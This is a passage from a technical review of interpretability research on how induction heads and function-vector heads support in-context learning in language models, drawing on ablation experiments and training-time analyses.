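| GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples, so the 57.5% is the share of GPT-J's successes that the vector can reproduce, not its accuracy on all queries. Including the other queries hardly changed the vector's effect. On 34 more tasks, the vector brought GPT-J to 46.1% without examples. It had little effect on a few of GPT-J's tasks, including finding synonyms and classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

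The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J continued sentences of the form "The word 'x', means" with the opposite of x in 1.5% of cases. Adding the opposites vector raised this to 55.2%. These sentences don't resemble a list of examples, so the effect does not depend on the few-shot format.

Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers further computation in the middle layers, since it had almost no effect when they added it in late layers. On this account, the heads supply something like "give the capital", and later layers combine it with "Egypt" to get "Cairo". The vector does not contain the answer itself, because a fixed shift between words can't produce opposites. Suppose that adding a fixed vector v to the representation of "big" gave the representation of "small". Since "big" is also the opposite of "small", adding v again would have to give "big". Then 2v = 0, so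 v = 0 and the two words would have the same representation.

Some of the heads that supply function vectors are also induction heads. Three of GPT-J's top ten function-vector heads had high prefix-matching scores (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56), but several of the others did not. A researcher who looked only at attention on few-shot prompts could easily miss this distinction. At the last colon of the capitals prompt, the top function-vector heads attend mainly to "Athens" and "Beijing", as a literal induction head would, because both words follow earlier colons. Their attention differs from an induction head's only on repeated random tokens.

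A function vector seems to do more than loose copying, in which the heads take in the earlier answers and promote similar words. The capitals vector does promote such words. When Todd and colleagues converted it directly into word probabilities, the top words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". To test whether this is enough, they built substitute vectors that matched each function vector only on the 100 words it promoted most. Without examples, the substitute gave 58.1% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 83.2% for the original, and 4.8% on opposites, compared with 48.2%.

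A head that loosely copies earlier answers might therefore supply much of what a model needs to name a capital, since the country in the query can indicate which one. It could not do the same for opposites, because their answers have no common theme. The capitals result is uncertain, however, because it varied widely between runs and a substitute that matched the whole vocabulary did worse, with 29.0%.

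Inserting a vector shows that the vector is enough to produce a behaviour, but only ablation can test whether the model depends on the heads the vector came from. The score used to rank heads also favours abstractive tasks, because Todd and colleagues computed it on those. A head that helped only with copying answers from the prompt would not rank highly, even though the resulting vectors also worked on many extractive tasks.

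### Copying whole words

Literal induction has another difficulty with translation, since a word and its translation often have different numbers of tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that copy the meaning of a whole word instead of the next token. They call these concept induction heads and the ordinary kind token induction heads.

To identify these heads, the researchers used words that a model splits into several tokens. For example, "waxwing", a bird, becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". One prompt contained some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens followed by only "w". In a second version, the researchers replaced the first half with other tokens, so there was no "waxwing" to copy. They took one head's output from the first version, at the position just before the final "w", and inserted it at the same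 position in the second.

A token induction head at that position would raise the probability of "w", the next token. Feucht and colleagues measured the probability of "ax", the token after that. A head that raises it is probably carrying information about the whole word. The concept-copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names and other multi-token terms. For the token-copying score, they used random tokens and measured the probability of the first one.

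In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each, the two scores were uncorrelated, and mostly different heads scored highly on each. When about to copy a multi-token word, token induction heads attended to its first token, while concept induction heads attended to its last, where earlier research had found that models tend to store the word's meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head while the model copied or transformed a list of ten words. In Llama-2-7b, removing the top concept induction heads made the model worse at translating words and at giving synonyms and opposites, but not at copying nonsense. Removing the top token induction heads made it fail at copying nonsense but left translation largely intact. The model could still copy English words after either removal, because either kind of head can do it. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but removing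 token induction heads gave less clear results in the fourth, Pythia-6.9b. The contrast was also weaker for words that consist of a single token.

Models without their token induction heads paraphrase text that they would otherwise copy exactly. Feucht and colleagues removed 32 of these heads from Llama-2-7b, which has 1,024 heads in total, and had it repeat a literary sentence. The model changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines", left out "not without pleasure" and reordered the ending, but kept most of the meaning. Llama-3-8b, with its token induction heads also removed, rewrote a Python loop as a more compact expression. These examples are illustrations, and the researchers chose to remove 32 heads because this caused paraphrasing without completely stopping the model from copying.

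Paraphrasing would affect the two measures of in-context learning differently. Loss depends on the exact next token, so a model that predicts "on" where the text has "to" does badly at that position, even if it captures the passage's meaning. Few-shot translation depends more on meaning than on the original wording. Losing token induction heads could therefore harm later-token prediction more than it harms few-shot translation.

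Concept induction heads carry a word's meaning, but a few-shot prompt also has to show what to do with the word. Feucht and colleagues separated the two using translation prompts with five worked pairs each. When they inserted the outputs of the top 80 concept induction heads from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt, the model tended to translate the Spanish word into Chinese. When they transferred the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt to a German-to-Russian one, the model tended to translate the German word into English.

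Todd and colleagues found signs of the same division by adding and subtracting function vectors. They took vectors for three tasks on lists of countries: copy the first, copy the last, and give the capital of the first. From these they computed a vector for giving the capital of the last country:

last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

GPT-J answered 60% of the queries correctly with this vector and no examples, and 32% with ten examples. This suggests that selecting a word and transforming it can be separate steps. But the method worked poorly for translating the last word into French, where GPT-J answered 6% correctly with the corresponding vector and 45% with ten examples.

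Sometimes one head does both jobs. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score, by a large margin. Across all heads, the two scores, which measure different kinds of contribution, had a weak positive correlation in every model.

### How separate examples combine

Todd and colleagues averaged over many prompts, so their function vectors do not show what each example in a prompt contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied these contributions mainly in Gemma-2-2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, on simple mappings such as country to capital and present to past tense. They computed a function vector for each prompt. They then let the last token attend only to one example and the query, to get the vector that each example produces separately.

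The full vector was close to a weighted sum of the separate ones:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the vector from example i, and wᵢ is a weight that depends on the example's position but is the same for every prompt in a batch. The sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, and it accounted for at least 87.5% of the variation. When Wang and colleagues inserted the sums into prompts without examples, the sums reproduced most of the real vectors' effect on accuracy. Each example therefore seems to contribute its own estimate of the task, and the function-vector heads add these estimates together.

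Some examples count more than others. In a prompt about the past tense, "walk → walked" is clear, but "cut → cut" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word". Wang and colleagues built prompts with three clear examples and seven ambiguous ones, so an even split would give the clear examples 30% of the attention. In the present-to-past task, function-vector heads gave them 32% when the researchers blocked attention between examples. The share rose to 61% in the unmodified model, where later examples can use information from earlier ones.

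This exchange between examples could help by directing the heads to better examples, or by improving the information the heads collect from each one. Wang and colleagues switched each effect on and off separately. Across the tasks and the Gemma and Llama models they compared, directing attention to better examples usually improved the function vector more than changing the information did. Changing the information sometimes improved the vector and sometimes made it worse.

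Which example got attention also depended more on the other examples than on the query. On most of the ambiguous tasks, replacing the examples with ones from an unrelated task moved attention away from the positions of the clear examples. Replacing the query mainly reduced the total attention to examples. The exception was tasks involving capital letters, where the query had more influence on which examples the heads preferred.

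Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found a different arrangement in a task with invented labels. Their prompts contain sentences such as "The soup was cold and the waiter rude", each followed by a label such as "foo" or "bar", and the model must label a new sentence. The task is extractive, since both labels are in the prompt. Gao and Gao traced the computation in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, working mostly with Qwen3-4B.

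The process resembles an induction circuit that operates on classes of sentences. In Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers act as the previous-token head by adding the class of a sentence, for example "complaint", to the vector of the label that follows it. When the model reaches the new sentence, it computes that sentence's class, and about 90 heads in the upper layers attend to labels with a matching class and copy them. Gao and Gao describe these upper heads as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class".

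As part of their evidence, they swapped parts of the computation between nearly identical prompts. When they exchanged the two labels, the effect passed mainly through the information the upper heads copy. When they replaced an example's sentence with one from the other class, the effect passed mainly through the information these heads match against. Replacing the sentence with another from the same class changed almost nothing. The circuit therefore stores the example's class and does not depend on its exact wording.

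No single head is essential to this process. Removing 20 of the upper heads together lowered the right label's advantage over the wrong one by 0.74 nats, which roughly halves the odds in its favour. Removing any one of these heads lowered the advantage by at most 0.09 nats, and removing 20 random heads from the same layers changed it by 0.02. Another 24 heads make the model less likely to predict whichever label came last. Removing them raised the right label's advantage by 1.39 nats, but also left the model biased towards the most recent label.

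The circuit also uses repetition as a signal that there is something to copy. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60–80% with two, and 96% with six. When no label repeats, the upper heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and copy nothing useful. Early heads that detect repeated tokens provide about half of the signal that shifts their attention away from the start. Gao and Gao could not identify the source of the other half.

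### Competing accounts

Gao and Gao's findings support the looser induction rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed, at least for tasks with a label to copy. The "June grape" task has the same structure as labelling sentences with "foo" and "bar". In both, a head compares the new item's category with those of earlier items and copies what followed the matching item. A model could plausibly extend induction to meanings this way, without a function vector that describes the task.

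The two 2026 studies differ on which examples attention heads favour. In the circuit that Gao and Gao describe, heads favour examples that match the query, while Wang and colleagues mostly found that heads favour examples that reveal the task, whatever the query is. The difference may come from the tasks. To label a complaint, a model needs the labels given to similar complaints, so matching examples are useful. To find the capital of Egypt, it gains little from choosing the country most like Egypt, because any clear pair shows the relation. Wang and colleagues argue that the two views are compatible, since attention can select among examples while the resulting vectors are still summed. Neither team has shown that one model switches between the two methods as the task changes.

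Part of the disagreement over induction heads is about what the term covers. Function-vector heads attend to earlier answers and use them to help predict a new one, which is induction in a broad sense. Feucht and colleagues note that Yang and colleagues call them "symbolic induction heads". If every head that generalises from earlier examples counts as an induction head, induction heads drive few-shot learning almost by definition. Testing whether they do requires a narrower definition, such as a high prefix-matching score on random tokens, and most of the top function-vector heads in GPT-J do not clearly meet it.

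Brown and colleagues left open whether models learn a rule from the prompt or recognise one from training. These are different processes, and in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found a separate circuit for each in two-layer transformers. They trained the transformers on sequences from Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had its own table of probabilities for moving between ten states, and the transformer had to predict the next state without being told which chain produced the sequence.

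When training included many different chains, the network formed an induction circuit. This circuit predicted the next state from how often each state had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which also worked for chains not seen in training. When training included only a few chains, the network memorised their tables. A different circuit pooled information from across the sequence to identify the chain and adjusted the later layers to predict from the right table. This circuit needed less of the sequence to predict well, but it failed on new chains. Its second attention layer showed little sign of induction.

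These networks are far simpler than language models, and their sequences are not few-shot prompts, but the distinction fits the evidence from larger models fairly well. A language model's training data pairs countries with their capitals many times, so the model may need the examples in the prompt only to identify the relation, and a function vector could then trigger recall of the capitals. The model cannot have learned in training that "foo" stands for a complaint, so it has to get that from the prompt, which a circuit that matches and copies can do. If this is right, function-vector heads will probably appear more important in studies that test only familiar tasks than in studies that test arbitrary labels.

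## What happens to each measure when induction heads are switched off?

Removing induction heads from large models usually lowers few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt, who measured both few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference on the same 12 models, attribute most of that drop to heads that also act as function-vector heads. When they left the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from the larger models hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, but it still affected the token-loss difference.

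### Evidence that few-shot tasks need induction heads

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, ranked the 4,608 attention heads of OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, by their importance on 14 tasks such as question answering and common-sense reasoning. They estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the loss on the right answer was to its output. They then removed 10% of the heads at a time, starting with the least important, and average accuracy changed little until about 70% were gone. Heads with high prefix-matching scores tended to rank as important, especially when the ranking came from few-shot prompts.

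Bansal and colleagues removed the least important heads first, so they never tested the model with only its induction heads missing. Yin and Steinhardt cite the study as evidence that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy, but it shows only that induction heads and important heads overlap. The overlap is also only partial, since the model's total prefix-matching score began to drop sharply once 40% of the heads were gone, well before average accuracy did. The model therefore probably didn't need all of its prefix matching to maintain its accuracy.

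Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, switched off induction heads in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. In each model, they took the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and replaced their outputs with average outputs. For comparison, they did the same to equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

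The main tasks used arbitrary labels, which the model could learn only from the prompt. In one task, "Q A Q A" gets the label "Foo" because two letters alternate, and "F I O E", which doesn't alternate, gets "Bar". In another, "grape shark" (a fruit and an animal) is "Foo" and "couch soldier" (furniture and a profession) is "Bar". To make word-for-word matching less useful, the prompts never included "mango monkey" as an example when the query was "mango shark". The word task also has a version with four labels.

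The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 50% with two classes and 25% with four.

| Model and task | Intact | 1% induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | 3% induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, alternating letters, 10 examples | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, 10 examples | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
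| Llama-3-8B, four-class word pairs, 20 examples | 78.3 | 55.2 | 76.5 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, alternating letters, 10 examples | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, 10 examples | 95.6 | 90.0 | 94.6 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, four-class word pairs, 20 examples | 77.3 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

Removing about ten induction heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the alternating-letters task by 31.6 percentage points, the largest drop at that level of removal. Removing about 31 lowered its accuracy to close to chance. InternLM2-20B's accuracy fell less on the letter task, but removing 3% of its heads lowered its accuracy on the four-class word task by 36 points.

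Models can often do ordinary classification tasks without examples, so for these tasks Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut this gain by 63.8% on a task of judging whether sentences are subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a task of classifying the sentiment of film reviews, removing the induction heads cut the gain by 113%, so the model then did worse with ten examples than with none. On a hate-speech task, however, removing induction heads from Llama-3-8B was not much worse than removing random ones.

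These percentages can exaggerate the effect when the gain from examples is small. If ten examples add only 4 points, losing 3 of them is a 75% reduction. The gain is also a difference between two accuracies, so it can shrink because accuracy *without* examples has risen. This happened when Crosbie and Shutova removed a random 3% of InternLM2-20B's heads and tested it on identifying what pronouns refer to. The gain seemed to fall more than when they removed induction heads, partly because the random removal had improved the zero-shot score. The token-loss difference has the same weakness.

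Removing a head stops everything it does, so Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention on the tasks with arbitrary labels. They left the induction heads running but blocked each token from attending to whatever had followed similar tokens earlier. At the last colon of a prompt, for example, these heads could no longer attend to the labels after earlier colons. With 1% of heads blocked, Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% on alternating letters, not much better than the 59.7% it scored with the heads removed. In InternLM2-20B, blocking 3% of heads lowered the score more than removing them did (61.2% against 72.5%), possibly because a blocked head attends to other tokens instead and passes on information from them, whereas a removed head contributes only an average.

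The blocking experiment is good evidence that these heads help by attending to earlier labels and similar tokens, but it doesn't show that they help by copying. Function-vector heads also attend to earlier answers at the last colon, so the same block would disable them.

### Heads that score highly on both

Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by prefix-matching score alone. In the models that Yin and Steinhardt studied, a long enough list of heads chosen this way also includes function-vector heads. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But in most models the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

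In a model with 1,024 heads, the 90th to 95th percentile is roughly 51st to 102nd place. Removing the top 1% of induction heads, about ten, leaves a typical function-vector head intact. Removing 10% also removes many function-vector heads, and their removal could explain the loss of accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations "with exclusion", going down one ranking but skipping any head in the top 2% of the other.

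In an invented model with 100 heads, A and B are the top two function-vector heads, and the induction ranking begins C, D, A, E. Removing the top three induction heads normally means removing C, D and A. If the top two function-vector heads are excluded, E replaces A. If accuracy falls from 70% to 50% without the exclusion but only to 67% with it, then removing A instead of E accounts for 17 of the 20 points lost.

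If the researcher removes only two heads from this model, both versions remove C and D. Likewise, in the seven real models without overlap, both versions remove the same induction heads when removing up to 2% of heads. Any damage from removing the first 1 or 2% in those models therefore cannot be due to top function-vector heads being among the heads removed.

This makes it harder to dismiss the results for Llama-3-8B, where removing 1% of heads caused the 31.6-point drop. Crosbie and Shutova did not measure function-vector scores, so a few of those ten heads may have had very high scores, as some heads in GPT-J do, and that could explain the drop. But if Llama-3-8B is like the seven models without overlap, the drop must have another explanation. Perhaps labelling letter patterns depends more on induction than most few-shot tasks do.

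### Few-shot accuracy

Yin and Steinhardt used seven models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. The models have between 48 and 1,200 attention heads. The researchers chose which heads to remove by induction score, by function-vector score or at random.

They computed function-vector scores on 26 tasks and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others, to avoid choosing function-vector heads partly for their effect on the test tasks. Of the 19, 11 came from the collection Todd and colleagues had used, and eight were new.

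When Yin and Steinhardt ignored the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads, removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova. Removing function-vector heads instead lowered it even more, especially in larger models. As they removed more heads, the two effects converged. They suggest that this was because the two sets of removed heads increasingly overlapped.

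In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads had about the same small effect as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The conclusions held when the researchers replaced a head's output with zeros or with the output of another random head.

The gap between the two types widened as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia, removing either type had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy. This model's function-vector scores are very low, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that it may be too small to have developed function-vector heads. If so, its "top function-vector heads" are just the highest-scoring of a weak set. The similar effect therefore doesn't necessarily mean that induction heads do in this model what function-vector heads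 do in larger ones.

Stronger function-vector heads do not seem to explain the trend. The highest function-vector scores were in the Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, while Llama 2, one of the largest models, had very low scores. Induction scores were fairly similar at all sizes. The models also differ in ways other than size. The top 2% of heads is a single head in the smallest Pythia and 24 heads in the largest GPT-2, and head width also varies a lot between models. The widening gap is consistent across these 12 models from three families, but this is not yet enough evidence to establish a scaling law.

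### Token-loss difference

Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference on texts from the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, code and other text, using ablations with exclusion. In models below 160 million parameters, ablating either type of head had no significantly greater effect than ablating random heads. In models above 345 million, ablating induction heads had a greater effect than ablating function-vector heads, but the gap shrank as models grew.

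Read literally, the statement about small models covers two of the 12 models, and the statement about larger models covers eight. Neither statement covers the models with exactly 160 million and 345 million parameters, although the researchers may have meant to include them.

| Heads removed | Few-shot accuracy | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, top function-vector heads spared | About the same effect as random heads above 1 billion parameters | Larger effect than removing function-vector heads above 345 million parameters |
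| Function-vector heads, top induction heads spared | Large fall, even in the largest models | Smaller effect than removing induction heads above 345 million parameters |
| Change in the gap as models grow | Widens | Narrows |

Elsewhere in the paper, Yin and Steinhardt summarise these results more strongly, writing that function-vector heads "strongly influence few-shot ICL accuracy but not token-loss difference" and that induction heads show "the opposite pattern". The smallest models don't fit this summary, because removing their induction heads had no clear effect on the token-loss difference. In the larger models, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the token-loss difference, but that doesn't mean function-vector heads had no influence on it.

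On both measures, function-vector heads become more important relative to induction heads as models grow. Their lead on few-shot accuracy widens, and their deficit on token-loss difference shrinks. If that deficit kept shrinking far beyond 7 billion parameters, the contrast between the two measures could disappear, although these experiments don't show that it would.

Kapl and colleagues measured the damage at each position and found that a small effect on the token-loss difference is also weak evidence that a head is unimportant for late tokens.

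Yin and Steinhardt's narrower conclusion, that few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference measure "two very different things", is well supported. Removing the same induction heads from the same models in the same way hurt one measure more than removing function-vector heads did, but hurt the other much less. If both measures tracked a single ability, we would expect the same ablation to do more damage on both.

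### Does sparing the overlapping heads settle the matter?

Heads in the top 2% on both scores stay on in both experiments. The other function-vector heads were still important for the few-shot tasks, but the other induction heads were not. A high prefix-matching score is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a head to matter on these tasks.

The experiment provides less evidence about why the mixed heads matter. In the invented model, head A accounts for most of the damage. It might matter because its output represents the task, because it finds and copies earlier answers, or because it builds its representation of the task by finding earlier answers. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from "FV-like behavior" in some of them. That is plausible, but sparing A shows only that A matters. To find out which part of A's output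 the model depends on, a researcher would have to change one part and leave the rest intact.

They also consider whether function-vector heads combine induction with some other mechanism. They object that removing function-vector heads "without significant induction scores" still does great harm. But their cutoff guarantees only that these heads are outside the top 2% for induction, and function-vector heads typically score higher on induction than about nine in ten heads, so some may well be doing some induction. A better objection is that if this moderate induction were what mattered, removing heads with *stronger* induction scores should do at least as much harm, and in the larger models it did less.

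The two scores also favor function-vector heads, because only the function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers. Sparing the top function-vector heads therefore spares heads already known to affect those answers, and the remaining heads probably matter less.

The result isn't true by definition, though, because a head could have a high function-vector score and still be unnecessary if other heads supplied the same information. Yin and Steinhardt also used different tasks for the score and for the test.

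Feucht and colleagues selected heads by their effect on copying rather than on few-shot answers. Llama-2-7b could still translate fairly well without its top token induction heads. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion without relying on function-vector scores to decide which heads to spare. The results were less clear in Pythia-6.9b, one of the models in which Yin and Steinhardt found a large gap.

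Redundancy is harder to rule out. Some of the spared heads can presumably do induction, so a model may keep part of the ability after losing most of its induction heads, and this could preserve its few-shot accuracy. The effect on the token-loss difference shows that the removed heads were useful in the larger models, but not that those models lost all of their induction. Measuring how well the damaged model repeats random sequences would test this directly.

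Yin and Steinhardt's results are also evidence only about literal induction heads. A head that matches meanings may have a low score on repeated random tokens, and if it also has a high function-vector score, their method counts it as a function-vector head.

### Later ablations

The version of Yin and Steinhardt's paper published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning keeps the claim that function-vector heads primarily drive few-shot learning. The closest thing to a replication is by Kapl and colleagues, who also used exclusion. In all three of their models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. They found the reverse for the token-loss difference. They scored few-shot answers by how many tokens they shared with the right answer, so partly correct answers got some credit.

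Their comparison also shows that how much induction heads matter for few-shot tasks depends on whether a model reuses layers to reach its depth. As they removed a larger share of the induction heads, few-shot performance fell further in the two models that reuse layers than in the standard one, even though all three apply 36 layers and were trained on the same data in the same order. Removing function-vector heads had less consistent effects across the three designs and the other sizes they tried. The agreement between Kapl and colleagues and Yin and Steinhardt makes a fluke less likely, but the objections to the method remain because both studies used the 2% cutoff and the same two kinds of score.

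*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that abstractive tasks still depend on function-vector heads in models trained without a reward for copying.

Newer experiments on copying and pattern detection still find large effects from removing induction heads. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could recall a list in order. Removing 50 induction heads left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a 0.28 probability of following one list item with the next, compared with 0.90 after removing 50 random heads. Removing a single head made little difference.

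*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) again tested the letter patterns with ten examples. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing one induction head had little effect on sequences that contained a pattern, but removing more than three effectively stopped the model from detecting the patterns.

These results may differ from Yin and Steinhardt's because the tasks differ. In serial recall, the model has to find an item and produce what came after it, which is almost exactly what an induction head does. In the letter and word tasks, the model can copy "Foo" or "Bar" from an earlier example once it has matched the query to the right class. Yin and Steinhardt classify 32 of the 45 tasks they use for scoring and testing as abstractive, including translation and naming capitals. Average performance across their tasks could stay high without induction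 heads even if performance on a few extractive tasks fell sharply.

Some of these effects may instead be due to overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. It would help to remove Llama-3-8B's induction heads, except any that are also top function-vector heads, and test the model on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks. If accuracy still fell towards 50%, the difference between the tasks would be the better explanation. If accuracy stayed near 90%, the original drop probably came from removing heads that belong to both types.

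## Do the two measures rise together during training?

Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy both start to rise early in training, around the time induction heads form. Token-loss difference soon levels off, but few-shot accuracy keeps rising. Function-vector heads become strong only after many more training tokens.

### A timeline in training tokens

Yin and Steinhardt studied seven Pythia models at eight checkpoints each, where a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. At each checkpoint they measured few-shot accuracy and the average scores of the top 2% of heads of each type. They give times in steps, each of which is one update of the weights. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) lists token counts for Pythia 1B that work out to about 2.1 million tokens per step, or 300 billion over all 143,000 steps.

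In all seven models, induction heads appeared near step 1,000, or about 2 billion tokens. Their scores rose sharply and then stayed level or fell slightly. Function-vector heads appeared near step 16,000, or about 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around the time induction heads appeared and also kept improving until the end.

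Two studies of other models add to the timeline. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests a model of roughly a billion parameters on few-shot tasks throughout its training. *Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a 162-million-parameter model copies random tokens.

| Training tokens | What happened | Where |
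|---|---|---|
| 1.6 billion | Few-shot answers began to match the format of the examples | Ren and colleagues |
| 1.85 billion | Token-loss difference levelled off at 0.5 nats | Lv and colleagues |
| About 2 billion | Induction heads appeared and few-shot accuracy started to rise | Pythia models |
| 2.5–5 billion | Token-loss difference jumped to about 0.4 nats, then stayed level | Olsson and colleagues |
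| About 4 billion | Few-shot answers began to follow the pattern in the examples | Ren and colleagues |
| 15 billion | Accuracy at copying random tokens surged | Lv and colleagues |
| About 34 billion | Function-vector heads appeared | Pythia models |
| Up to 300 billion | Few-shot accuracy and function-vector scores kept rising | Pythia models |

The order of the rows is less certain than it looks, because a token count means different things in different training runs. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with different batch sizes (the number of texts in each step) and context sizes (the length of each text in tokens). They then fitted a formula for the number of training tokens N at which the prefix-matching score starts to climb:

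N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38, with T = e^13.26

B is the batch size and C the context size. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens needed by about 55%, and doubling the context size raises it by about 30%. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Pythia uses batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, or 2.1 million tokens a step. For these settings, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, or step 390. This step marks only the start of the climb, so it is roughly consistent with strong induction heads near step 1,000.

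Aoyama and colleagues found that model size did not significantly affect the timing, but *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that larger models learn to repeat sequences sooner than smaller ones trained on the same data. The disagreement may arise because the first result is about where a head attends, while the second is about what the whole model predicts.

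The events between 1.6 and 5 billion tokens are too close together to order across different runs. The gap in Pythia between when induction heads and function-vector heads appear is much safer evidence because both times come from the same models. With eight checkpoints per model, though, each time is approximate.

### Format first, then the pattern

Ren and colleagues followed both kinds of in-context learning in a single training run. Their model has 20 layers with 16 attention heads each. They trained it on SlimPajama, a cleaned public collection of text, for 40,000 steps of about 4.1 million tokens each, and saved a checkpoint every 200 steps.

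Ren and colleagues divide in-context learning into three levels. Loss reduction means predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. Format compliance means giving the same kind of answer as the examples, such as a number, whether or not it is right. Pattern discovery means working out the rule behind the examples and giving the right answer. They expected the levels to appear in this order, by analogy with Noam Chomsky's proposal that people learning a language grasp its surface structure before its deep structure.

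For the second and third levels they made up simple tasks, in which the model sees several labelled pairs of words and then has to label a new pair:

| Task | Kinds of word | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Fruit and month, or furniture and profession | The order decides the label: "apple, January" is 0 and "April, orange" is 1 |
| Four classes | Fruit and month | Fruit–fruit is 0, fruit–month is 1, month–fruit is 2, month–month is 3 |
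| Nine classes | Fruit, animal and month | Each ordered pair of categories has its own number |
| Judging a relation | Subject and verb, verb and object, modifier and object, or part and whole | "true" if the words have the relation, otherwise "false" |

On the two-class tasks, extra examples began to improve the format of the answers at step 400 (1.6 billion tokens). The same improvement began at step 600 on the four-class task and at step 800 on the nine-class task. By step 1,000, the model answered with a number almost every time if the prompt contained 20 examples, and after step 3,000 one example was usually enough.

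The model took longer to learn to give right answers. Ren and colleagues put the start of pattern discovery at about step 1,000, or 4 billion tokens. With 20 examples, the model reached considerable accuracy on the classification tasks around step 1,400 and began to improve on the relation tasks around step 2,000, or 8 billion tokens. Accuracy levelled off after about 10,000 steps, or 41 billion tokens.

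Getting the format right also raises accuracy by itself. If a share f of the model's answers are valid labels, and it chooses among k labels at random, it is right f/k of the time. On a two-class task, accuracy can climb from zero to 50% before the model has learned anything about the rule. Ren and colleagues point out that the task is harder than a choice between two options, since the model picks its answer from a vocabulary of 92,544 tokens. But once it reliably answers 0 or 1, only accuracy above 50% shows that it has learned the rule.

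The first level appeared from the start of training, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw a late jump. Both results can be right, because the two teams measured different things. Ren and colleagues compared the average loss over the first 50 tokens with the average over 50 later tokens, starting at either the 50th or the 450th. Olsson and colleagues used token-loss difference, which starts from the 50th token and so leaves out whatever the model gains before then. Suppose that early in training a model has an average loss of 6.0 nats over the first 50 tokens, 5.6 at token 50 and 5.5 from token 450 onwards. By Ren and colleagues' method it already gains 0.5 nats from context, but its token-loss difference is only 0.1. The models that Olsson and colleagues studied did use context up to about token 50 even before the phase change.

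Ren and colleagues therefore did not show that few-shot ability arrives after the jump in token-loss difference. If their model had its jump at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, as other models did, the jump would have started after format compliance and overlapped with the beginning of pattern discovery. Measuring an ability by accuracy can also make it seem to emerge later than it did. When Aoyama and colleagues tested a model on repeated random tokens, the right token moved up the model's ranking as soon as induction heads formed, but accuracy rose slightly later because it counts only the top-ranked token.

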